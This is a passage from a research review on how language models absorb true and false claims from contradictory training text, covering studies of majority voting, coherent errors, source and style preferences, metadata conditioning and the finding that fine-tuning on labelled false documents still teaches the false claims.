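Some clustering is nearly inevitable, because it follows whenever some pages are more accurate than others. If errors on any given page are independent of one another, the probability that two statements from the same page are both false is

*p*² + *V*,

where *p* is the average error rate and *V* is the variance of the error rate between pages. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all pages are wrong in 5% of their statements and the other half in 25%. The average error rate is 15%. After one false statement, the probability that the next one is false rises to about 22%, and after three it is almost 25%. It can't go any higher, because even the less accurate pages are right three-quarters of the time. The strength of the signal therefore depends on how much accuracy varies between pages.

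*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a study at Google, gives some idea of how much accuracy varies between websites. The study used software to extract 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from over two billion web pages. Its method repeatedly estimates how accurate each site is and how likely each fact is to be correct. It treats a site as accurate if its facts seem correct, and a fact as more likely to be correct if it comes from accurate sites. It also estimates how often the software misread a page, to avoid counting the software's mistakes as the site's.

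Dong and colleagues scored 5.6 million websites this way, and about half had an estimated accuracy above 80%. All 15 gossip sites they looked at scored in the bottom half, although most ranked highly by PageRank, a measure of a site's standing based on links. The researchers also checked ten facts from each of 100 random sites that scored above 90%. They judged 85 of these sites trustworthy. They rejected the others because the facts were trivial or off topic, or because the software had misread them, rather than because the sites were wrong.

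This is better evidence than the MAVEN-Fact figure because it concerns whether statements match the world, but it has weaknesses. Dong and colleagues didn't check a comparison group of low-scoring sites by hand, so we don't know how much less accurate those were. The method also relies on agreement between sites, so an error that many sites copied could look correct. Extracted facts such as birthplaces are easy to look up, and accuracy may vary differently on matters such as medicine.

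Conspiracy texts provide evidence that doubtful claims on different subjects appear together. *Interconnectedness and (in)coherence as a signature of conspiracy worldviews* (Miani, Hills and Bangerter, 2022) compared them with other texts about the same events and found that the conspiracy texts mixed more topics and had more in common with one another. This fits the example of a page that moves from claiming the moon landing was faked to claiming the Earth is flat. But the study compared kinds of text rather than individual statements, and a statement isn't false just because it appears in a text that mixes topics.

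Such claims may appear together because the same people believe them. According to *Still very much dead and alive*, a paper on incoherence in conspiracy thinking, one of the most reliable findings in the field is that people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others, even when the theories are unrelated or contradict each other. Similarly, in the four-token world, the two attributes in a false text are linked only by how the program chose them.

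In real text, though, conspiracy theories also share a distrust of official accounts. A model could learn that writers who call the moon landing a hoax often go on to say that the Earth is flat. It would then predict the second claim from the first without representing either as false.

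## What does a model learn when its training texts contradict each other?

In the four-token world, the correct attribute of every subject was also the most common one. On the web it often isn't, because people make conflicting claims about many subjects. The simplest account is that a model trained on contradictory texts reproduces the frequency of each claim, as in the calculation for the knuckle myth. But a model's probabilities don't fully determine which answer it will give.

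### How a minority of correct texts can win

Suppose that 40% of the texts on some question give the right answer, and three different wrong answers appear in 20% each. A model that matches these frequencies will be right 40% of the time if it picks an answer at random according to its probabilities. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will be right every time, even though most of the texts were wrong.

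A setting called temperature allows anything in between. At temperature *τ*, the model raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here the right answer is twice as likely as each error, so its new probability is

2^(1/*τ*) / (2^(1/*τ*) + 3).

This is 40% at a temperature of 1, 57% at 0.5, 84% at 0.25 and 99.7% at 0.1.

The right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong answer, even if the wrong answers together outnumber it. If the wrong texts all made the same mistake, lowering the temperature would make the model wrong every time instead of 60% of the time. Yes-or-no questions are the worst case because they have only one wrong answer, so all the mistaken texts agree.

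In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version of this. If all sources answer the same questions equally often, a model that matches their frequencies can't do better than the best source, because its average score is the average of theirs. Choosing the most likely output amounts to a majority vote, which can beat every source. They tested this on chess, with models that learned only from human games. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. One trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of variety in its data.

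Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same with facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They simulated 100 writers describing a fictional world. Each writer was right about only 20% of it and made mistakes independently of the others. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on these descriptions. The model's most likely answers were right over 80% of the time, but answers sampled at a temperature of 1 were about as accurate as a single writer's.

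An older experiment with images shows where this tolerance ends. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The network was still about 91% accurate. When they made some wrong labels more common than others, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one.

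As with Condorcet's theorem, the vote works only if people make different mistakes, and many people share a popular misconception. Abreu and colleagues suggest that a model could still do well if people write mostly about what they know. If one person in ten knows the truth about knuckles and the other nine believe the myth, the truth will appear more often than the myth only if each informed person writes more than nine times as much about knuckles as each of the others. In a second simulation, where each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model became more accurate as writers stuck more closely to their own subjects, and with enough writers it was almost perfect. Real people may do the opposite, if they tend to leave out true beliefs that seem too obvious to mention.

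Following the majority also can't help with facts that appear only once in the training texts, such as many people's birthdays. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a link between such facts and invented answers.

Deployed models don't always favour what is most common in text. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 of them in 96 categories. The models' most popular answer was also the most common in ordinary text in only 14 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but made up only 4 of 828 answers in the vegetable category. This is a reason not to assume that models simply repeat the most frequent word, but it isn't evidence about truth, because these questions have no right answer. A word's frequency in text also isn't the same as how often people give it as an answer.

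### Random and coherent errors

Voting can explain why a model gives the right answer when errors are scattered, but it doesn't show whether training favours the truth by more than its frequency would predict. *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics in which half of the solutions were wrong. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The problems covered arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. The first models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, and later ones had up to 3.08 billion.

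Some models were trained on text with random errors, in which the program that wrote the corpus made one plausible mistake at a random step. These errors are like typing mistakes or misremembered dates. Other models were trained on text with coherent errors, in which the program applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type, more like a consistent but false theory. For example, 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* equals 2*x* + 15. A random error might give 2*x* + 11, while a false rule that multiplies only the first term in the brackets gives 2*x* + 5.

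One test is to compare the probability that the model gives to a problem's correct solution with the probability it gives to a wrong one. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs, but most of this apparent preference arises because each pair includes only one of the possible errors. Suppose that half of the training solutions to a problem are correct and the rest are split equally among five errors. A model that only matches these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 10%. The correct solution is then more probable than any single error, with 83% of the pair's combined probability, even though the model gives half of its probability to wrong solutions and has no preference for the truth. With *n* equally likely errors, this share is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 100% as *n* grows.

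Krestnikov therefore listed every error that the program could have made on each problem and calculated

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(error)),

where the sum covers all of those errors. A model that only matches frequencies scores 50%, however many errors there are.

On this measure, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a 59.0% share when the errors were random. Comparing the correct solution with a single error would have given 77.6%, making the preference look about three times as large. In a second corpus, where each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong solution, the share was 59.4%. The model therefore favoured correct solutions over random errors by only about nine percentage points more than frequency predicts. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the share in the second corpus was 50.1%, which is no preference.

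On the main corpus, the smaller models scored below 50% even when the errors were random, and the smallest scored only 18.6%. In a related test, a model of the smallest size trained without any false solutions still assigned more than a third of the probability to wrong answers, because it hadn't learned the mathematics well enough. The low scores therefore don't mean that the smaller models were biased toward false answers.

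The preference persisted when random errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four different errors for every correct solution, frequency alone would give the correct solution 20%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%, or 31% on problems where the right and wrong solutions were equally long.

Krestnikov also had the models write their most likely solutions. At 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors got 52.8% of problems right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a coherent rule. Unlike a coherent rule, random errors split the probability of being wrong among many answers, so the correct answer can more easily be the most likely one. This probably explains some of the gap.

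### Errors that a model can predict

A coherent rule differs from random errors both in being a rule and in letting the model predict exactly which wrong answer will appear. To separate these two differences, Krestnikov trained larger models on problems where the program made a wrong answer by adding an amount from a fixed list of ten to the correct answer. The last digit of one number in the problem decided which amount to add, so a model could learn the pattern. For instance, the wrong answer might be 4 too high whenever that number ended in 3 and 7 too low whenever it ended in 8. The table shows the share of probability that models gave to the correct answer on problems whose right and wrong answers were equally long.

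| Wrong answers in the corpus | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One coherent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| One digit decides the error | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

A fixed rule behind the errors lowered the correct answer's share below what its frequency would predict, but only when the model could learn the rule. When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49% at 474 million parameters. When the choice depended on every number in the problem, no model learned the rule, and the share was 54.8%, almost the same as with random errors.

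The shares below 50% don't show that the models had adopted the false rule. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the error that the rule produced. The rest of the probability missing from the correct answer had gone to other wrong answers, so the models may just have become less sure of the correct one. The corpora with random and learnable errors also contained different problems, which could explain some of the difference in their results.

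### When the false system is more common

A coherent false rule produces only one wrong answer per problem, so the simple comparison of two solutions is fair here. Krestnikov used this comparison to test models trained on data where the false rule was in the majority. When 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. A model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would have preferred the majority version every time, so the small model seems to have learned them only roughly.

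Krestnikov then replaced names and numbers in Wikipedia paragraphs to see whether the results carry over from mathematics to ordinary prose. In the coherent version, each substitution was the same throughout, so that every mention of Paris might become Oslo. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they didn't filter out the consistent falsehood here either. When the substitutions were random, the figure was about 70%, from which Krestnikov draws no conclusion. It doesn't show a preference for truth, because a model that only matched frequencies would have scored close to 100%, given that there were so many different false versions.

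These models learned only from the altered corpus. In a full training corpus, a page that put the Eiffel Tower in Oslo would conflict with maps, timetables and travel guides. A false story would have to be consistent with all of them to be as coherent as the substitution. Some beliefs come close to this level of coherence. For example, a school of alternative medicine may have its own textbooks, journals and case reports that all agree with one another.

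### A withdrawn explanation

The first version of Krestnikov's paper explained the results by compression. If a model gives a token probability *p*, a program can use that prediction to store the token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a model with a lower loss lets the program store the training text in less space. A correct rule covers many solutions at once, whereas each random error needs its own description. A coherent false rule takes no more space than the true one. On this account, training favours whatever is easiest to compress, so it favours true statements only when the false ones follow no coherent rule.

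The main evidence came from corpora for which the program picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. As the number of rules rose from one to ten, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the correct solution rose from 46.6% to 88.3%. This fitted the theory well, because more rules take more space to describe. But more rules also allow more wrong answers. When Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers, the correct answer's share fell from 47.9% to 38.7% as the number of rules rose.

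A second test lengthened a single false rule by giving it more numbers to store, from 1 up to 64. This also raised the correct answer's share against one error, but not against all of them. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer a 55.6% share against the shortest rule, an unexplained exception to the general finding on coherent errors.

The current version withdraws the claims that models prefer the truth more strongly as the false alternative becomes longer to describe, and that models of every size prefer the truth. It keeps compression only as a possible interpretation. The remaining findings are that these models don't filter out falsehoods that are consistent or that they can learn to predict, and that they modestly prefer truth to errors they can't predict. These findings come from models much smaller than deployed ones.

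### Do models favour formal text?

In these corpora, a solution's style gives no clue to whether it is right. On the web, rival versions of a claim often differ in style, and a model already trained on a lot of text may not treat them equally. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Formality is Favored* with LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model that had undergone ordinary pretraining. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. For each person, five texts in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. The researchers fine-tuned the model on all these texts, then checked which version it assigned a higher probability when the facts were stated in short, plain sentences.

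Both versions were fictional and equally common, so neither truth nor frequency could explain a preference for one of them. Yet the model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version 63.9% of the time and to the social media version 60.7% of the time. It preferred scientific reports to novels and social media nearly as often. It preferred correctly spelled texts to misspelled ones 59.5% of the time. It had almost no preference between newspapers and scientific reports, or between novels and social media.

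Newspapers still beat novels 64.8% of the time when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just favouring the style closest to the test sentences. The newspaper version won 80% of the time on birth dates but only 55% on employers. Among the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with size and reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models, tested in Chinese, showed a weaker preference.

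Li and colleagues suggest that during pretraining a model learns which features predict that a text will agree with the rest of the corpus, and then learns more readily from texts with those features. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to made-up newspapers in two groups, A and B. For some people, extra texts with no source supported group A's version over group B's by nine to one, while for others there was only one text from each group. After training, the model tended to prefer group A's version even for the people with no extra texts. When the extra texts supported both groups equally, it had almost no preference.

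The same method could change the preference for formal text. The preference for newspapers disappeared when extra texts supported the newspaper and novel versions equally often, and the model preferred novels when the extra texts supported them by nine to one. This is good evidence that a model can learn to prefer a style because texts in that style agree with others. It's weaker evidence that LLaMA's original preference arose this way, since Li and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining corpus.

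None of the versions was true, so the model was using agreement with the majority rather than accuracy. Where the majority is usually right, as with the dates of well-known events, a style that agrees with it will also tend to be accurate. A model that learns to trust formal writing this way could then trust it on a subject where informal writers are right and formal ones are not, or where formal text is scarce. A preference learned from agreement might, like clustering, help with the knuckle myth, but Li and colleagues didn't test a real misconception.

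### The losing version doesn't disappear

A preference of 60% or 64% means the model still chooses the less favoured version fairly often, and other work suggests it keeps both. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, built on Li and colleagues' method. They continued pretraining four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on short biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, either their university or their employer. They trained a second copy of each model on biographies of the same people, with the contradictory ones removed.

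Pham and colleagues then prompted both copies for the disputed fact and read off what each would have predicted at every layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' predictions became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the predictions of the copy trained without contradictions became even more certain, while the other copy's became less certain as probability moved to the competing answer. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last layers.

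The researchers could sometimes change the answer by copying in activations from a single layer of the version of the model trained without contradictions. At the best layer, this worked in 21% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. With real facts that change over time or that people dispute, it worked in only 14% to 43%. Results from tidy fictional biographies may therefore not reveal much about how models store a real controversy.

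Even so, the fictional result is consistent with the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, where the model seemed to compute both a truthful and an untruthful answer before giving one of them. If models store real contradictions in a similar way, how often each version appears in the training corpus would only determine which one the model favours by default, and cues in the prompt, such as the apparent writer or source, could lead it to give either.

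## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

When Li and colleagues attributed conflicting biographies to made-up newspapers, the model came to favour the newspapers that most other texts supported. So a model may be able to learn to trust a source as well as a style. Trusting a source can mean several things, and a model can do any one of them without the others. It might identify the news agency Reuters as more reliable than an anonymous forum. It might learn more from Reuters during training, so that a claim there changes its later answers more than the same claim on the forum would. Or it might give Reuters's version when it answers a question with both pages in its prompt.

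Models are good at recognizing well-known news outlets and have evidently absorbed their reputations, which may not match how accurate the outlets are. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested seven models that can read images, varying a news page's brand, web address, author and format separately from its content. The brand and address could affect a model's credibility rating more than the content did, while the author and format almost never had a significant effect. On screenshots of real sites, the New York Times and Reuters scored highest and the Sun, a British tabloid, scored lowest.

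### Learning more from a reliable source

It is hard to test whether a model learns more from some sources than from others, because real sources also differ in subject, style and how often other pages repeat their claims. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by inventing sources that meant nothing to the model before training.

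The researchers took 4,000 famous people and six simple questions about each, such as when the person was born and what they did. They replaced every name with a random alias, so a training text might ask what "xyz" did and answer "queen". Separate texts, called definitions, linked an alias to a real name. Each definition consisted of a tag, the alias and the name, such as "Cleopatra". The tag was a random string of six characters that represented the source.

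In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with one tag were always right, and definitions with the other were always wrong. A right definition might say that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and the answers about xyz would fit Cleopatra. A wrong one might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK. A definition never appeared in the same text as the questions about its alias, so the model had to store the definition to use it. Only the right definitions helped it predict the answers.

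In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This stage included no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Yet the model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it was implicit because ordinary training produced it without any special method.

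The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model over 20 runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant. The model predicted both kinds of definition equally well during training but made less use of the unreliable ones when answering, so the difference was not simply a failure to memorise them. The gap was wider when the researchers asked the model directly who an alias was. On that test, however, the model did better with definitions that had a third tag, which it had never seen before the second stage, than with those that had the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag.

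They also varied how well the tags predicted which definitions were right. When the tags had no predictive value, the model treated both tags alike. When the tags were correct 95% of the time, the model relied more on a wrong definition with the reliable tag than on a right one with the unreliable tag, even though other training texts contradicted the wrong definition. A model that treated websites this way would learn an error from a usually accurate encyclopedia more readily than a fact from a usually inaccurate forum.

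The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at one billion parameters. Size may matter partly because the task depends on knowing facts such as where Socrates lived. The effect also appeared in a network that classified images and, weakly, in a small network trained from scratch on numbers. It almost disappeared when definitions gave the real name before the alias.

The effect also depended on batch size, the number of texts a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters. Each text pushes the parameters in some direction, called its gradient. Training in small batches tends to lead to parameters for which different batches push in similar directions. If a reliable definition and the questions about its alias push in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradients of definitions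 and their questions were more similar when the definitions had the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on those definitions. As expected from this explanation, larger batches weakened the effect, and it nearly disappeared when one batch held the whole dataset. But the model then did worse at everything, so the batch-size result is hard to interpret.

The model probably doesn't answer by recalling which tag each definition had, because a linear probe could not identify from the model's activations which tag had introduced an alias. The source seems to affect how the model learns a claim without leaving a record that the model could use later.

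### From random tags to real sources

The random tags made the problem unusually easy. There were only two at first, each was always right or always wrong, and each appeared many times in training alongside questions that showed which it was. A real website is right about some things and wrong about others, and most of its claims never appear again in a form that would test them. "Reliable" also meant only that a definition agreed with other training texts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a conspiracy theory with enough consistent support could teach a model to trust the wrong sources.

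Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked for the effect in more realistic documents. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and papers that presented false facts as true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They then rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions were well known and credible, fictional but believable, or absent. The model believed the false facts to about the same degree in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

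This counts against a strong effect of named sources, but it doesn't directly test how a model chooses between them. Within each version, all the documents asserting the fact had the same apparent credibility, so the model never saw a credible source contradict a dubious one. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so 40,000 may have been enough to produce belief regardless of the source. The drop with everyday language fits Li and colleagues' finding that models favour formal text.

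### Telling the model where a page came from

Developers normally leave a page's address out of the training text, so a model has to infer the source from the wording. Adding the address might make sources easier to learn about. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding a special token to high-credibility texts helped in experiments on synthetic data, and that they suggested website names would help in the same way. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li measured a text's usefulness by how often other documents covered the same subject, not by its accuracy.

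Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested the idea on real web pages. In their method, MeCo, every page begins with its site's address for the first 90% of pretraining. The last 10% uses plain pages, so that the model also works without addresses. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

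The results are weak evidence that addresses make a model more truthful. Only one of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, measures truthfulness. MeCo raised the score on it from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on the larger amount of data reached 37.8%. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, and with 817 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

Including an address in the prompt can also change a trained model's accuracy. On a test of common-sense knowledge, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. GPT-3 similarly scored higher when its prompt introduced a thoughtful "Professor Smith". Gao and colleagues ran experiments that included replacing the addresses with meaningless codes, and concluded that addresses help in training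 mainly by grouping pages from the same source. If so, the model would still have to learn which groups are accurate.

Fan and colleagues compared web addresses with other labels, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When trained with addresses, the model did as well after 60 billion tokens as it did after 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. Topic labels, format labels and scores for educational quality made no clear difference to how fast it learned. The result for quality scores is surprising, since they look more like labels of reliability than addresses do. But a classifier computed each score from the page's own text, so the score may have added little information.

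Addresses helped only when the test prompt included five worked examples, and then by about one percentage point. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from MeCo, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible explanation for the need for long prompts. Higuchi and colleagues generated strings of symbols from 32 combinations of grammatical rules, and labelled half of the training strings to show which rules had produced them. They gave each model the start of an unlabelled string to complete. Given five symbols, a model trained without labels completed the string grammatically 81% of the time, while one trained with full labels never did. Given 50 symbols, the figures were 83% and 82%. Probes suggested that the model trained with labels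 had not learned to infer the rules from a short extract, presumably because the labels had often made this unnecessary.

If web addresses had the same effect, a model trained with them might become worse at judging a writer from a few sentences, the ability the persona hypothesis relies on. This is a guess, because Higuchi and colleagues measured grammar. Fan and colleagues measured general knowledge and reasoning, so the only direct measure of truthfulness in these studies is Gao and colleagues' single TruthfulQA result.

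### Preferring the better source when answering

When a chatbot searches the web, its prompt includes the sources and their addresses. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measured whether models discount the unreliable ones. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models being tested couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The documents were in the style of seven sources, ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to 4chan, fan fiction and anonymous conspiratorial rants. The models being tested had been through post-training, and the prompts told them to ignore untrustworthy documents.

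In one task, a model was asked a question, such as how large an agency's budget was, and saw only an unreliable document that answered it. The model was supposed to decline to answer. In another, it also saw a reliable document with a slightly different figure, and was supposed to give that figure. In the last task, the model wrote a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and failed if it included the unreliable document's fact. The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction and any reliable document was in the style of Britannica.

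| Model | Fan fiction alone | Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

The three models that reason before they answer nearly always chose Britannica's figure over the one in the story, so they could act on the difference between the sources. When they had no better source, they usually repeated the story's figure. Larger models in the same family were not clearly better than smaller ones.

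Every model could identify the more reliable sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked, so poor recognition doesn't explain these failures. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme mentioned only in the fan fiction.

Models did worse on real news. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted a contradictory detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 28.8% of the time and Gemini 24.0%. But in nearly all of its failures Gemini answered "I don't know", which is a milder fault than repeating the wrong version. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

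In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which sources models prefer, without telling the models to look for unreliable documents. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's nationality. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, individuals or social media accounts, and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both individuals and social media accounts.

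Repetition overcame this preference. When the social media version appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's, even when both copies came from the same account and so added no evidence. The average shift was 30 percentage points when both copies came from one account and 34 when they came from two. But when a single table named both accounts as its source, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still sided with the government. The models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of independent witnesses, which is the mistake that would lead a model to believe the eleven copying reporters.

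Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference between sources. Schuster and colleagues also fine-tuned one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept most of the model's original preference.

### When the document says the claim is false

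A label such as "this story is false" should be easier to learn from than a web address, which is only indirect evidence of whether a text is true. In 2026 Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues tested such labels with six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents that presented each claim as true, then opened and closed each document with several sentences warning that it was fabricated. For each claim, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on the labelled documents.

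Before fine-tuning, the model's answers agreed with the claims 2.5% of the time. This rose to 92.4% after fine-tuning on documents without warnings, and to 88.6% after fine-tuning on documents with warnings. When the researchers put the documents with warnings in the prompt instead, the model agreed with the claims only 15.3% of the time. The model could therefore understand the warnings, but training on them had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues call this Negation Neglect, and found it in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1.

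Other labels failed too. A smaller Qwen model came to assert the claims more than 97% of the time even when the documents described them as fiction or gave them a 3% chance of being true. Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't prevent this either. But corrections that gave the true version, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, reduced agreement with the false claims to about 40%.

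Denials worked when they were in the same sentence as the claim. When documents said that Sheeran "did not win" the race, the model almost never claimed that he had. Mayne and colleagues tested two false claims this way, and the model agreed with them 0% and 7% of the time. The 7% was for the claim that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied this when asked openly, but sometimes filled in "dentist" when completing a sentence about him.

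Even a denial within a sentence may not affect everything the model infers from the claim. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not". The model linked an alias to a name more strongly after "is" than after "is not", but the wording made no difference to its answers about attributes such as the person's country.

Negation Neglect may occur because a model has to predict every sentence after the warning, and those sentences assert the claim. The model can lower its loss by making the claim more likely everywhere, whereas asserting it only after a warning requires learning an extra distinction. Mayne and colleagues showed that a model can learn this distinction. When they added replies that denied the claim to the training data, the model learned to deny it in conversation while predicting the labelled documents just as well. But when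 they removed those replies and continued training, it soon began to assert the claim again. They conclude that training favours representing the claim as true.

This is also evidence against implicit meta-learning in real models. If pretraining had taught them to learn less from text with obvious signs of unreliability, an explicit warning should have had that effect. Such warnings may be too rare in ordinary text for a model to learn what they predict.

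The wording of a fact-check could greatly affect what models learn from it. Models learned the invented claims from documents that resemble an article retelling a myth at length under the heading "False", but not from documents with wording like "cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis". A fact-checker who wants models to learn the correct version should therefore put the denial in the same sentence as the claim, state the truth directly, and avoid long passages that tell the myth as if it were true.

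The experiments probably exaggerate the danger for most topics. The models trained on many documents that told the same story in detail. A typical fact-check explains why a claim is wrong, and other pages usually give the true version. Models also train on many novels without treating their events as real, perhaps because so many other pages discuss them as fiction. Retracted scientific papers may be a closer match to the experiments, since a journal often leaves the text unchanged and adds only a notice. In rough early trials, Mayne's group found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusion, yet reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. The model might have learned the conclusion from copies without the notice, so these cases don't establish that it ignored the notice.

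## How do encyclopedias, forums, news and the general web differ in accuracy?

Favoring formal writing or well-known outlets makes a model more accurate only if that text is more accurate. This is hard to check because no published audit seems to give the rate of false statements for each kind of text in a training corpus. Researchers have instead counted contradictions in Wikipedia, rated whole news outlets for reliability and asked dermatologists to judge advice on Reddit. These measurements aren't directly comparable, so any ranking of the sources depends partly on what we know about how people write and correct them.

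### What a web corpus contains

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl into 24 formats, after removing duplicates and obvious junk. A large model labelled a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. The table shows the percentage of text in eight of the formats, and how those percentages changed when the researchers kept only the top-scoring 15% or so of the text, according to either of two widely used quality filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.

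| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

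"Knowledge articles" are written in a neutral style and come from moderated sites such as Wikipedia or from other reputable publishers. Before filtering, personal blogs supplied more than six times as much text as these articles. The two kinds of forum together supplied about as much as news. The labels describe a page's style, purpose and origin, and Wettig and colleagues point out that they don't capture factual errors.

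Wikipedia used to make up much more of the training text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists its share as 76% for BERT, a Google model from 2018, and 3% for GPT-3. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04% of Olmo 3's training text, which is still more than two billion tokens. Some developers have instead relied heavily on conversation, including Google, which took half of PaLM's text from forums, social media and other dialogue.

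### How accurate is Wikipedia?

Wikipedia asks its editors to cite published sources, and almost any reader can correct a mistake. These rules should remove many careless errors, but they protect less against mistakes that the published sources share. They also work only where someone is checking the text, and a fairly small group of editors writes most of the content.

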